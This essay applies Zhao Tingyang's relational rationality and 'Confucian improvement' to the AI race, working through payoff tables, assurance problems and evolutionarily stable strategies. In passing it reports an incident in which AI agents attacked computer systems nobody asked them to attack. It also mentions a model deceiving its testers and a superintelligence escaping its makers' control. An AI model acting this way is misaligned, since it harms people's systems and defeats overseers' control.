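# Zhao Tingyang's relational rationality and Confucian improvement applied to the AI race

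## The AI race and Zhao Tingyang's theory of tianxia

Zhao Tingyang is a Chinese philosopher who has worked for more than two decades on a theory of world order named after *tianxia*, an old Chinese word meaning "all under heaven". Two of its principles concern how rivals should choose when each can hurt the other. Relational rationality means putting the reduction of mutual hostility ahead of the pursuit of one's own exclusive gain. Under Confucian improvement, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone gains from it. Zhao was writing about the world's states, but the principles bear on any contest that all the players can lose. The AI race, in which states or firms compete to build the most capable AI first and caution slows a competitor down, may be such a contest.

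### The race in late 2026

American AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete with one another, while the United States competes with China, whose companies release rival models as open source. Much of the intensity comes from the expectation that this competition will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, or to superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. Some analysts think the first country to develop either could dominate the rest. President Donald Trump expressed a similar view when he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

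Caution slows AI development. A company that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals that time to catch up or pull ahead, and the researchers and computers it devotes to safety are not making its next model more capable. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and draws people and money away from it. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn about safety. If many parties can build AGI, the least careful of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

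Oddly, many of those racing to build AI in 2026 have asked for someone to slow them down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta petitioned the American government for tools to slow AI if needed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons that day. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

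Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them alone: letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The other two need the cooperation of the rest of the industry and then of other governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, a belief that companies can build it safely, and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this to mean that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. A company loses much less under a law that binds every competitor than by stopping alone, so it can sincerely ask for the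 law and keep racing until it comes.

An American law would not bind China, though, so the two countries would still face the same problem, with no shared legislature to solve it. In his September essay, Amodei asked for coordination with China and also urged Washington to withhold advanced chips from it. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. On that reading, a Chinese slowdown would simply help the United States get further ahead.

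The American and Chinese governments have agreed on some things about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, both sides said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits how fast anyone builds AI. In the same week as the November agreement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Chinese president Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

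Whether China is racing at all is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear, because they see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public Chinese talk of beating the United States to superintelligence. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race almost entirely to American sources. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans believe the story. If they are right, the race depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and those beliefs can change.

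### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. Individual rationality means choosing whatever best serves one's own interest, given what one expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

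In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. In an AI race, cooperating means taking the time needed for safety, and defecting means rushing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by switching alone.

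If the reward for defecting against a cooperator drops from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can hunt hares alone. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

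A now prefers to cooperate if B will, and to defect if B won't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and which one the parties reach depends on what they expect. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating brings A 3*p* on average, and defecting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. A may therefore want to cooperate and still defect because A isn't sure enough of B, which is the assurance problem. Assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings 1 + 4*p* on average, which is more than 3*p* at every value of *p*.

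The right table for the AI race depends on how much a racer values a rushed victory. Anyone who takes Trump's slogan literally will assign a high payoff to rushing when the other side doesn't. If a racer instead thinks a rushed superintelligence would escape its makers' control, that payoff will be low, and the game starts to look like a stag hunt. Fear of the rival can reverse that shift. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind an adversary. In the tables, this means replacing the 0 for lagging behind with a much lower number. How much a country fears the other's victory depends largely on how hostile it believes the other to be.

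The last standard term is the Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. Suppose two labs have payoffs of 1, 1, and the first finds a cheaper way to train its models, which moves the payoffs to 4, 1. This is a Pareto improvement because the second lab has lost nothing. A move from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a strict Pareto improvement because every party gains. The first example assumes that the second lab doesn't mind falling behind, but in a race it probably does. Much of a race is about relative gains, meaning what a party gains compared with its rival. If relative gains matter to the second lab, its payoff has dropped below 1 and the change was not a Pareto improvement.

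### Zhao's tianxia

Zhao studied at Renmin University and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy in Beijing, where he is now a professor of philosophy. His first book on tianxia, *The Tianxia System*, came out in Chinese in 2005 and became a bestseller. In an interview with a Russian journal, *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, Zhao (2024) describes that book as only an introduction. He says the finished theory is in a second Chinese book, from 2016, which adds a new concept of politics and an "ontology of coexistence", the thesis that to exist is to exist alongside others. Joseph Harroff's English translation of the second book appeared in 2021 as *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order*.

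For Zhao, tianxia is a possible world order that includes every people and treats no one as an outsider. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, he gives the word three layers: the physical earth, the shared will of all its peoples, and a political system responsible for the whole. Tianxia exists only when all three coincide. Zhao finds the model in the Zhou dynasty (about 1046 to 256 BC), which held together many small, largely self-governing states through alliance and ritual more than through conquest. The historian Peter Zarrow notes in a 2025 review of *All under Heaven* that Zhao grants this was more an ideal than a reality. States would survive in a modern tianxia, but a "world sovereignty" would limit their powers on questions that affect all of humanity. Cultures and religions would stay different, and Zhao asks only that they be compatible.

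Zhao's theory rests on an unusual definition of politics. In an interview that the sociologist Sari Hanafi published as *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (2024), Zhao calls politics "the art of changing hostility into hospitality". He contrasts this with the views of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, for whom politics begins with recognising an enemy, and Carl von Clausewitz, who saw war as the continuation of politics. Zhao sees war as the failure of politics, and he considers a politics that can't at least reduce hostility to be only "war of a kind".

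A new tianxia would rest on what Zhao calls three "constitutional concepts":

- **Internalisation of the world** brings all nations into one shared system, so that no country can push the costs of its actions onto outsiders, because there are none.
- **Relational rationality** gives the minimising of mutual hostility priority over the maximising of exclusive interest.
- **Confucian improvement** requires that any party gains if and only if all the others gain too.

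Internalisation is the most ambitious of the three. In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a decision, and a careless AI developer creates one by taking a risk that everybody else has to share. Zhao's remedy is to put everyone inside the same system, which he compares to Noah's Ark in the Russian interview. Nobody aboard gains from a hole in someone else's part of the hull. But a shared danger doesn't by itself produce a shared system, and Zarrow complains that Zhao says almost nothing about how to reach one or what it would look like.

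Zhao would accept part of that complaint. He tells his Russian interviewer that tianxia is political philosophy, not a political strategy or a kind of diplomacy, a field he says he never studied. He thinks it belongs to the future, because present-day strategies all remain within power politics and a world system would have to wait for material conditions such as better AI, abundant energy and a common currency. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to the AI race, which is happening in a world Zhao thinks is not ready for it. Relational rationality and Confucian improvement look easier to borrow than internalisation, because two rivals could in principle adopt either one while remaining separate states or companies.

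Many critics suspect that the order would have China at its centre. The political scientist June Teufel Dreyer, whom Zarrow cites, describes the tianxia system as "a Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals". In *Tianxia*, an essay written jointly with Zhao, his friend the French philosopher Régis Debray asks in what language the world would write its constitution and who would name the judges. Debray thinks that every federation needs a dominant power to create it, and asks whether a Chinese peace would replace the American one. Zhao replies that tianxia has no place for a king because "the system itself is king", and compares it to Switzerland, where some citizens can't name their president. He told the Russian journal that the fear is completely groundless, and that in an interdependent world domination has become a way for the dominant power to destroy itself.

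Zarrow largely clears Zhao of the charge that tianxia is a cover for Chinese expansion. He thinks the charge fits some of the wider Chinese writing on the subject but "clearly does not apply to Zhao". He does criticize the book for special pleading for Chinese wisdom and for overlooking China's own record of empire. That seems fair, but Zhao's intentions don't determine what a powerful government might do with his vocabulary, and the example of Switzerland doesn't answer Debray's question about who sets the system up. There is a similar suspicion in the AI race. Chinese officials took an American call to slow down for everyone's safety as a bid for hegemony, and many Americans would take a Chinese call for relational rationality the same way.

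Game theorists already advise rivals in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt to make the game a repeated one, answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, compensate the side that would otherwise lose, reassure each other, and verify each other's actions. None of this requires anyone to treat reducing hostility as a goal in itself, or to refuse a gain that the other side doesn't share. Do Zhao's two principles add anything to this advice for parties in a race?

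## Relational rationality: reducing mutual harm before pursuing one's own gain

In November 2019, a group of philosophers met Zhao at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of *All under Heaven*. The exchange, published in Chinese as *Berlin Debates*, probably contains his clearest argument for relational rationality.

The principle ranks reducing mutual hostility above exclusive interest, meaning whatever a party can enjoy only by keeping others out, such as sole ownership of a superintelligence. Zhao does not object to self-interest as such. *The Ontology of Coexistence* (Zhao, 2012) argues that the best things a person can get are usually shared ones, like friendship, trust and respect, which nobody can enjoy alone. *The "Relational Turn" in International Relations* (Chen Nahui, 2022) describes a 2011 paper in which Zhao similarly argued that securing the relationship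 first makes each side's own interests safer. He presented this as both an ethical position and a more far-sighted calculation.

His definition doesn't specify whether "hostility" means ill will or acts that damage or threaten the other side. Luise Müller, one of the Berlin speakers, interpreted the principle as minimising mutual harm. That reading is more useful for the AI race, because a lab that rushes out a badly tested model can hurt everyone without wishing anyone ill. Reducing ill will would prevent this only if the lab rushed because it feared a rival.

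### From wanting to exist to putting safety first

Müller asked whether the conditions of fair coexistence follow from the logic of cooperation itself. Zhao answered with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. People can say no. Because they can, they see possibilities and have to choose how to exist.
2. To exist is to want to go on existing.
3. To exist is to exist alongside others, so coexistence comes before existence.
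4. Anyone who wants to go on existing among others should avoid risk. Mutual safety therefore ranks first, and reducing mutual hostility comes ahead of maximising one's own interest.

Step 1 is harmless. It explains why there is a choice to make at all.

Zhao calls step 2 "quasi-analytic", meaning that it is almost true by definition, given that everyone dies. That seems too strong. People die for causes, and states fight wars they might not survive. The officials whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about might also gamble with survival. But Zhao can rely on the weaker claim that most parties, most of the time, care more about surviving than about most of what they could win.

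There is also a gap between what people want and what they ought to do. Ralph Weber, a professor at Basel, objected in Berlin that Zhao blurs the distinction between "is" and "ought". Zhao replied that David Hume was right to separate the two in knowledge, but that they are joined in the things people make. A constitution exists because somebody thought it ought to. That's true, but it only explains where constitutions come from. People who value supremacy build institutions too, and building them doesn't show that supremacy was the right thing to value.

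Zhao could avoid this problem by making the argument conditional: if you want to survive, you should put reducing hostility first. The argument would then be practical advice, and whether it is good would depend on the facts.

Step 3 is the ontology of coexistence. Descartes began from "I think, therefore I am", which a mind could assert alone. Zhao replaces it with *facio ergo sum*, "I do, therefore I am". Almost anything a person does needs other people to permit, support or recognise it. Being a good person, for example, means being good to someone. He concludes that a human life, as opposed to a human body, comes into being through relations with others.

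This is plausible as an account of persons, but it doesn't establish as much as Zhao needs. Everyone depends on *some* others, but it doesn't follow that everyone depends on *every* other. A lab depends on its engineers, investors, suppliers and customers. It doesn't obviously depend on a rival lab, and it might do very well if that lab closed.

The argument is weaker still for states, as Zhao partly concedes. Chen explains that Zhao follows the ancient Confucian thinker Xunzi, who held that people start out cooperating because none of them could survive alone, and fall out only later over how to divide the proceeds. Thomas Hobbes held instead that people start out in a war of all against all. Zhao thinks Hobbes was wrong about individuals but right about groups, including states, so the premise is least secure for states, though a racing superpower would need it to hold.

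Step 4 contains the biggest jump, because "I depend on others" doesn't imply "I should put reducing mutual hostility first" without a further premise. A country that depends on a foreign supplier for its oil could befriend the supplier, but it could also find another one, build up a stockpile or invade. All of these deal with the dependence, but only the first reduces hostility.

In his essay on saving the world from chaos, Zhao adds the premise that people can live if and only if they let live, because otherwise everyone will suffer "unbearable retaliation". He also argues that rivals copy hostile strategies until those strategies no longer work. The prospect of retaliation makes the argument look much stronger. A should put reducing hostility first if B can hurt A badly, A's hostility makes B more likely to do so, and A has no easier way to become safe.

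But those conditions don't always hold. Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, pointed out in Berlin that a party strong enough to dominate the others for a long time may find it rational to keep doing so. Zhao agreed. He brought up Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, about a universe of alien civilisations without morality. He said Nietzsche was right that only the weak need morality, but added that, luckily, all human beings are weak.

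This large concession matters a great deal for AI. Someone who expects superintelligence to make its owner invulnerable thinks this luck is about to end, at least for the winner, so Zhao's argument gives them little reason to hold back. The argument is stronger than ever for someone who expects the owner to lose control of the superintelligence, because they think everyone, including the winner, is about to become weaker. These two people disagree about what superintelligence would do, and ontology can't settle that.

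Taken strictly, giving priority to reducing hostility means that any reduction, however small, outweighs any gain, however large. A country would have to give up half its income to cut the yearly risk of war from 1.0% to 0.9%, which hardly anyone would accept. A more sensible version would put reducing hostility first only while hostility is high enough to threaten survival, and let each side pursue its own gains once it falls below that level. Zhao's definition doesn't specify the level.

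Zhao told Müller that this argument was purely theoretical, that it fixes only a starting point, and that nobody can derive the most effective practical strategy from it. He also doubted that any theory could be certain to work in practice, because human nature and circumstances have too many variables.

### Sums and gifts

Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at Kassel, asked what relational rationality can do that individual rationality can't. He suspected that suitably restrained self-interest would be enough. Zhao replied with deliberately odd arithmetic.

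| Sum | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | Each side gets a fair share. Zhao thinks this is almost impossible, since no rules are completely fair to everybody. |
| 1 − 1 = 0 | The two sides ruin each other. |
| 2 + 0 = 2 | The winner takes everything, or nearly everything, as in 1.8 + 0.2. |
| 1 + 1 = 3 | The two sides together get more than they could have got separately. |

According to Zhao, individual rationality leads to one of the first three results, while relational rationality aims at the fourth and rules out ruin and winner-takes-all. He admits that 1 + 1 = 3 is absurd as mathematics. His first example of it was love, which he later replaced with friendship and ordinary cooperation because he considered love too rare to be typical. When two parties fully trust each other, the cost of doing business between them falls almost to zero, and each can call on the other's help.

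His other examples come from traditional Chinese villages. Neighbours helped each other put up the frame and roof of a house for free. At harvest time they took turns working in each other's fields so that nobody missed the season, and they didn't track who had gained more. When young people married, their friends gave them money to set up home.

The extra unit can come from working together, as in a harvest. Suppose two farmers have fields that ripen a few days apart, and each field has to be cleared before the rain. Working alone, each farmer saves one load of grain and loses half a load. If both work on the first field and then the second, they each save a load and a half, which raises their combined harvest from two loads to three.

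Zhao insists that these gifts aren't charity. They also differ from trade, because the return gift can be worth more or less than the original. The gifts are meant to build a close relationship, whereas a trade can end one as soon as both sides have paid. He cites the anthropologist David Graeber, whose book *Debt* treats circulating gifts of this kind as a foundation of early human institutions. Zhao says the custom has been dying out since the 1990s as capitalism has spread in China, and that some people now see it as a burden on their freedom.

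Villagers have advantages that racing labs lack. They expect to live next to each other for life, they can see who helped with the harvest, and they lose little when a neighbour has a good year, whereas a lab may lose when its rival does well. Sharing safety research is probably the nearest equivalent to helping with the harvest. A lab that shows its rival how to catch a model deceiving its testers gives up little of its lead, and it gains if the rival's model would otherwise have endangered everyone. Showing the rival a cheaper way to train models, by contrast, would help it catch up.

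Another problem is that the sums list results, but a party can choose only its own actions. If a farmer works for three days in a neighbour's field and the neighbour then stays at home instead of helping in return, he has not reached 1 + 1 = 3, even if his intentions were relational.

### Whose standpoint?

Gosepath exposed this problem by asking Zhao whether a relationally rational person reasons from the individual's point of view or from that of the whole group, as a kind of collective agent. If it's the individual's, Gosepath thought, then Zhao's insight fits within ordinary rational choice theory, broadly understood. Life is a repeated game, and self-interested people who think far enough ahead will take others' reactions into account.

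Zhao said that he didn't want to replace or transform individual rationality. He thinks practical reason includes at least three kinds of rationality, none of which reduces to the others. Individual rationality serves one's own interest. A community needs collective rationality to make decisions together, and Zhao thinks that adding up individually rational choices often fails to produce it. Relational rationality is for resolving conflict and balances the selfishness of individual rationality. He considered adding Jürgen Habermas's communicative rationality, which seeks agreement through reasoned discussion, but decided that it was only individual rationality under the constraints of conversation.

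This helps but doesn't quite answer Gosepath. Zhao's reply implies that one should reason from the standpoint of the relationship, but individual people in Washington, Beijing or San Francisco make the decisions, and Zhao didn't say what they should do when the three kinds of rationality conflict. His earlier essay was less even-handed, saying that relational rationality should have priority over individual rationality in political and economic practice. The two statements are compatible if the priority applies only where parties can hurt each other. A lab could then bargain hard over its office rent but treat a dangerous rival differently.

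"Put reducing hostility first" can mean at least three things: a rule for one agent's choices, a standard for judging outcomes and institutions, or a change in what the agents want. Zhao's writings contain support for each, but he doesn't clearly separate them. The prisoner's dilemma makes the differences clear. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both sides cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. For simplicity, each defection counts as one hostile act.

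If relational rationality is a rule for one agent's choices, A compares the number of hostile acts that would follow from each option. If B cooperates, there will be none if A cooperates and one if A defects. If B defects, there will be one if A cooperates and two if A defects. A therefore cooperates whatever B does, and gets 0 when B defects. A lab's chief executive could apply this version immediately, but it's also the version a ruthless rival would most like the chief executive to adopt. A could look further ahead and conclude that rewarding B's defection will bring more hostility later, in which case the rule may permit some resistance. But A's choice then depends on a prediction about how B will react, and the rule alone can't settle it.

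**A standard for outcomes and institutions.** On this reading, mutual cooperation is the best outcome because it contains no hostile acts, and mutual defection is the worst. When B defects, the standard condemns what B did but gives A no instructions. Its advice is for whoever can change the rules. Suppose a treaty fines every defector 3 points. A lone defector now gets 2 instead of 5, and mutual defection pays −2 each. Cooperating is better whatever the other side does, since 3 beats 2 and 0 beats −2. (Whether anyone could collect the fine is another matter.)

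Counting hostile acts isn't enough, though. If A gives in and stops resisting, there may eventually be no hostility left to count, even though B still takes everything. Zhao clearly doesn't want that, because he rejects 2 + 0 = 2 as well as 1 − 1 = 0. But the definition of relational rationality doesn't exclude peaceful domination, so he needs Confucian improvement to rule it out.

In *A Political Philosophy of World*, Zhao (2008) says that attention to relations changes the goal of a game from maximising one player's interests to maximising what the players share. Suppose A and B each come to value mutual cooperation 3 points more, and nothing else changes.

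| With a shared gain of 3 | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. A now does better by cooperating if B cooperates (6 instead of 5), but still does better by defecting if B defects (1 instead of 0). So this reading contradicts the choice rule when B defects, which is when A most needs guidance.

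How much A needs to trust B depends on the size of the shared gain, *s*. If B cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings A *p*(3 + *s*) on average, and defecting brings 1 + 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 1/(*s* − 1), provided that *s* is more than 2. With a shared gain of 3, A has to think B is more likely than not to cooperate. With a shared gain of 5, a probability just above one quarter is enough. The threshold never falls to zero, so even people who care a great deal about each other have some reason to check whether the other will cooperate.

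The change also has to happen on both sides. If only A comes to value the relationship, B still gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator and only 3 for cooperating. B will defect, and if A sees this coming, A will defect as well. A could avoid this mutual defection by coming to hate taking part in any hostility, whoever started it, but A would then cooperate even with a defector and get 0, as under the choice rule.

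I find no single reading in Zhao that covers everything he says.

Relational rationality is probably best read as a standard for institutions, because Zhao calls it a "constitutional concept" and told Müller that no practical strategy follows from it. But 1 + 1 = 3 makes most sense as a change in what people want, and the "far-sighted calculation" in his 2011 paper sounds like a rule for choosing.

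### Maximin, altruism and Qin Yaqing

Relational rationality differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, although Zhao's talk of avoiding risk makes them sound alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's worst payoff is 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so a maximin player defects. In the stag hunt, maximin players all hunt hares. Maximin protects A against B, but Zhao wants to reduce the danger that A and B pose to each other, which can require A to accept more risk in the short run.

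An altruist who values B's payoff as much as A's own adds the two together. Cooperating with a defector scores 5 and defecting against one scores 2, so the altruist cooperates and is fairly content with the result. For Zhao, that result is 2 + 0 = 2, one of the failures. He also told Müller that altruism is too rare and fragile to support a stable society.

The Chinese term *guanxi lixing* can also cause confusion, because the international relations theorist Qin Yaqing uses it too. Qin and Nordin's *Relationality and rationality in Confucian and Western traditions of thought* argues that whether an action is rational depends on the actor's relationship with the specific other it affects. The closer the relationship, the more it influences the decision, which they call the "intimacy rule". Their example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members can rationally treat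 one another differently from how they treat Australia or Iceland. Importance can override intimacy, so ASEAN may still give way to the United States because of US power in the region.

Qin's idea is partly an attempt to explain behaviour. Guzzini (2024), in *Relationalism(s) unpacked engaging Yaqing Qin's theory of world politics*, reads it as both a view of what the world consists of and a theory of how politicians act. Zhao is mainly saying how they *should* think. The two ideas differ greatly in practice, because for Qin a government can be rational in treating a distant rival more harshly than a friend, whereas Zhao's principle matters most between near-enemies.

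Qin and Nordin also say that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is rational in a single round but irrational once the players know each other and expect to play again. Game theorists have long said much the same about repeated play, so this doesn't offer a new tool for dealing with the AI race. Qin and Nordin differ from Zhao on ontology as well. He puts coexistence before existence, while they hold that the self and its relations come into being together.

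Shang Huipeng (2017), in a Chinese critique of Qin's theory, objects that if relationships determine everything a state does, the state becomes a spineless creature like a jellyfish, with no motives of its own. Zhao's version largely avoids this problem because it puts much more weight on what people choose to do, and his principle would be pointless if they couldn't choose to be less hostile.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

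To reduce the harm they do to each other, rivals need some idea of what counts as harm. Zhao's best answer is his revision of the golden rule. The traditional Confucian version tells people not to do to others what they wouldn't want done to themselves. In the Russian interview, *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future* (2024), Zhao replaces it with a rule against doing to others "whatever others would not like you to do to them". In Chinese, the revision changes only one character, from "oneself" to "others".

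The old rule makes my tastes the measure of how I treat you. If I don't mind insults, it lets me insult you. Zhao thinks all traditional ethics shares this fault because it starts from one subject's point of view, and that his revision removes the egotism and is truly reciprocal. In Berlin he compared it to Kant's categorical imperative, a command that binds everyone whatever they want, except that his version governs relations between people rather than the individual will.

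The revised rule seems to improve matters for rivals who misread each other. An American official who thinks that cutting off China's supply of advanced chips is purely defensive would have to consider how China sees it. But the rule also lets anyone veto an action by objecting to it, so a thief could veto being sent to prison. China might object to an American lab training a larger model, and the lab might object just as strongly to anyone stopping it. Parties that know their objections will count also have a reason to object to more things.

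Zhao could reply with a proposal he makes elsewhere in the Berlin exchange, that everyone receives human rights at birth as a kind of advance payment, and that people who violate a right of others lose the corresponding right themselves. Applied to the golden rule, this would give the thief's objection to prison less weight. He also distinguishes what people want from what they need, as with pupils who don't want to learn what a good teacher is trying to teach them. Both ideas would limit the veto, but they would also undo some of the revision, because somebody other than the objector would have to decide who has violated whose rights, or what the objector really needs.

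Robin Celikates, another philosopher at the Free University, pressed this point by asking who gets to define harmony, rightness and the common interest, and by what procedure. Settling such definitions is itself a political act. Zhao wants a world of many peoples and cultures, so he has to expect deep disagreement about these definitions, and a standard fixed in advance can't resolve a conflict that is partly about that standard.

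Zhao answered that his three constitutional concepts are political and don't depend on any particular ethics. He said "harmony" is a misleading translation of the Chinese word *he*, which meant compatibility in early political texts. His 2008 paper illustrates the idea with an old story in which a minister tells his lord that a good soup needs different ingredients that improve one another, and that nobody would enjoy a soup made by adding water to water. On this view rivals only have to find out whether their ways of life can exist together, and needn't agree on what is good. Zhao granted that if a particular politics or ethics supplied the definitions, the result would be just another kind of politics, as Celikates feared.

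Compatibility is a more modest goal than a common good, and the United States and China could probably discuss it more easily. But it doesn't settle who must give way when two aims are incompatible. If Washington thinks it is safe only with a lead in AI, and Beijing thinks it is safe only without an American lead, both can sincerely want to reduce hostility, yet each will ask the other to move first. Celikates seems right that this calls for a political decision.

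However, the two governments could begin without agreeing on a general definition. As the revised golden rule suggests, each could list the acts by the other that it would regard as hostile, then look for items on the other's list that it could give up without losing much. Sabotaging the other side's data centres might be one such item, but trying to stay ahead, which matters most in a race, almost certainly would not be.

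## The test of universal imitation: what happens when rivals copy a strategy

Zhao has another argument against trying to stay ahead, and it doesn't require rivals to agree on what counts as hostile. They only have to copy each other. In his essay on saving the world from chaos, Zhao describes an "imitation test" in the form of a game:

1. The players start in a Hobbesian state of nature, and each tries to get as much as possible for itself.
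2. One player finds a strategy that works. It may be friendly or hostile.
3. The others notice and copy it, so the inventor's advantage doesn't last.
4. This continues until everyone has learned every successful strategy. The players are now "equally smart or equally stupid", and their strategies settle into a stable equilibrium.
5. A strategy is irrational if it defeats its own user once everyone has copied it. A rational strategy keeps paying when everyone uses it.

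Suppose a country taxes its neighbour's goods to help its own factories. The factories sell more at home for a while. Then the neighbour copies the tax, and both countries lose customers abroad. Zhao concludes that only strategies that put coexistence first can pass the test, because they alone give nobody a reason to retaliate.

Zhao's test differs between his 2008 and 2009 works. In his 2008 paper, a way of behaving must not harm anyone's interests when everyone copies it. *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (2009) rejects a strategy only if it backfires. If two AI labs both hire away a university's best researchers, both labs may do well while the university suffers, so the strategy would pass the 2009 test but fail the 2008 one.

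Either version also needs a point of comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection leaves each side worse off than mutual cooperation but better off than cooperating with a defector. The test makes most sense as a comparison between everyone copying one strategy and everyone copying another.

### Kant's law and evolutionary stability

The test resembles Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as a universal law. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will that everyone do it and still expect to get his loan. For Kant, the false promise is wrong even if nobody follows the man's example or ever discovers that he lied.

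Zhao's players, by contrast, actually watch and copy each other. Zhao's own objection to Kant is different. In his paper on the ontology of coexistence, he calls Kant's kind of reasoning a monologue, because one person decides alone what everyone should accept, whereas values need other people's approval. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, reports that in Berlin Zhao praised the categorical imperative and proposed adding two more. One would cover rules that people need to deal with each other at all, such as not speaking in a private language. The other would govern relations, taking the form "*p* if and only if *q*".

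The phrase "when universally imitated" in Zhao's test could be read as a hypothetical or as a prediction. If the copying is hypothetical, the test is close to Kant's, and racing is wrong even for a lab that nobody could catch, though that lab would need a moral reason to care. If the copying is a prediction, a lab has a selfish reason to hold back, but only if the prediction is correct. The game of learning and copying fits the second reading better, and only that reading is likely to persuade a purely self-interested racer.

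Zhao also describes tianxia as "a stable evolutionary strategy". This sounds like the evolutionarily stable strategy of game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, the few who try something else do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that the evolution needn't be biological and often means change in beliefs and norms, which suits Zhao's purpose.

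More exactly, write E(X, Y) for what a player of X gets against a player of Y. Strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). With the payoffs for the two games that came up earlier, the results are:

| Strategy | Payoff if everyone uses it | Payoff to one player who switches | Passes Zhao's test | Evolutionarily stable |
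|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Defect, prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Cooperate, stag hunt | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Defect, stag hunt | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

Zhao is wrong to treat his test of universal imitation as the same thing as evolutionary stability. His test measures how well a strategy does when everybody adopts it, while evolutionary stability measures how well it holds up against a few who don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two tests give opposite results.

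Zhao's account of the Zhou dynasty illustrates the difference. In his 2008 paper, he writes that some lords under the late Zhou kings found the central government too lenient because it gave rewards and never punished. It had also run out of land to hand out and no longer had the wealth or the army to keep order. Those lords set out to become superpowers. Zhao writes that the system declined because it was "too good to exist". It worked while everyone followed it but had too little protection against those who stopped.

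### Nuclear weapons and stability without trust

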